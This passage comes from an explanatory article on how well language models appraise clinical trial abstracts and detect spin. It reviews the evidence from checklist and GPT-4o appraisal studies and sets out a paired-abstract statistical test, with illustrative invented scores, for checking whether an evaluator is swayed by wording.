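The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no" would have been right 70% of the time on the depression abstracts. Mixtral was most accurate mainly on questions where nearly all the abstracts had the same answer. Agreement between the experts also varied, with kappa ranging from 0.38 on whether the abstract described the trial design to 1.00 on whether it gave a registration number.

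For spin, the larger problem is that most of the questions cover only whether the abstract reports something, such as the number of patients analysed or the source of funding. Only two questions in the COVID-19 set come close to testing for spin. The first is whether the interpretation matches the results, and the second is whether the conclusion balances benefits and harms. A high total could hide failure on both, so anyone who uses a checklist this way should report these two answers separately. Guo and colleagues' dental abstracts showed that even human graders can pass a spun conclusion on the first question. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably find missing information more reliably.

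Olsson (2026) tested the Critical Appraisal Skills Programme checklist, which calls for more judgement. Two second-year medical students appraised 12 trials in ear, nose and throat medicine, each with and without help from GPT-4o, with a month in between. GPT-4o also appraised the trials alone. Two specialists then graded the appraisals without being told who had produced them.

The study found no statistically significant differences in completeness, overall quality or the correctness of yes-or-no answers. The accuracy of written explanations did differ across the three conditions (P = .04), but no pairwise comparison remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The students reported that GPT-4o saved time and helped them identify limitations.

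With 12 trials and two students, the study can't show that GPT-4o appraises research as well as a student, let alone an expert. The study also didn't vary the wording of the trials, so an evaluator could do well on this test and still be susceptible to spin.

### A test before trusting an evaluator

Whichever remedy a user chooses, the way to find out whether it works is to test the complete evaluator on spun and neutral pairs. Both versions should report the same facts, and the prompt should be the one the user plans to use in practice. The spin effect is the average difference within pairs, with

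95% interval = average difference ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of pairs, and t is about 2. If s is 2 points, 30 pairs give an interval of about ±0.75 and 100 pairs give about ±0.4.

Comparing within pairs makes the estimate more precise, because a promising drug tends to get a higher score in both versions. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 across trials, and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.68. The standard deviation of the differences is then 2.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.68)) = 2. With 30 pairs, the confidence interval would be about ±0.75, compared with about ±1.3 if the user ignored the pairing.

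The user should set a margin in advance and pass an evaluator only if the whole confidence interval for its spin effect lies within that margin, as with claims that two drugs are equivalent. A spin effect that isn't statistically significant is not enough. With a margin of half a point, an evaluator tested on 30 pairs can't pass even if the average difference is exactly zero, because the interval is too wide. With 100 pairs, the average would have to be within about 0.1 of zero, and an evaluator with no spin effect would pass less than 40% of the time. About 170 pairs would raise that to 80%.

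The test also needs abstracts whose evidence differs. Some should describe trials with a clear benefit, in both plain and confident wording, with results that justify the confident wording. The invented scores below show why.

| Evaluator | Inconclusive trial, neutral | Inconclusive trial, spun | Clear benefit, plain | Clear benefit, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
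| Ignores the abstract | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Marks everything down | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Follows the wording | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Punishes confidence | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The first three evaluators have a spin effect of zero, but only the first is useful. The second gives a clear benefit no extra credit, and the third gives it only one extra point. A user could therefore also require a minimum difference between the clear and inconclusive trials, perhaps two points, with the whole interval above that minimum. The last row shows how an evaluator could overcorrect, as AlpaCare 7B did on the spun abstracts. It also shows why the test needs successful trials with confident wording.

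It also helps to include trials whose narrow confidence intervals rule out any worthwhile benefit. A good evaluator should rate the treatments in these trials below those in inconclusive trials. If it rates both equally low, it is probably treating every nonsignificant result as proof of no effect.

Li and colleagues' approach is a good way to analyze the results. They averaged the differences within each paper, then estimated uncertainty by resampling whole papers. Scoring an abstract ten times makes its average score steadier, but the abstract still counts only once. The individual differences are also worth checking, because an evaluator that adds three points to half of the spun abstracts and subtracts three from the rest would have an average spin effect of zero.

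The pairs should be new to the model, and the neutral versions should vary in their phrasing. The user should adjust the prompt using some of the pairs and save the rest for the final test. The user should repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes, because the same instructions had very different effects on the 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested.
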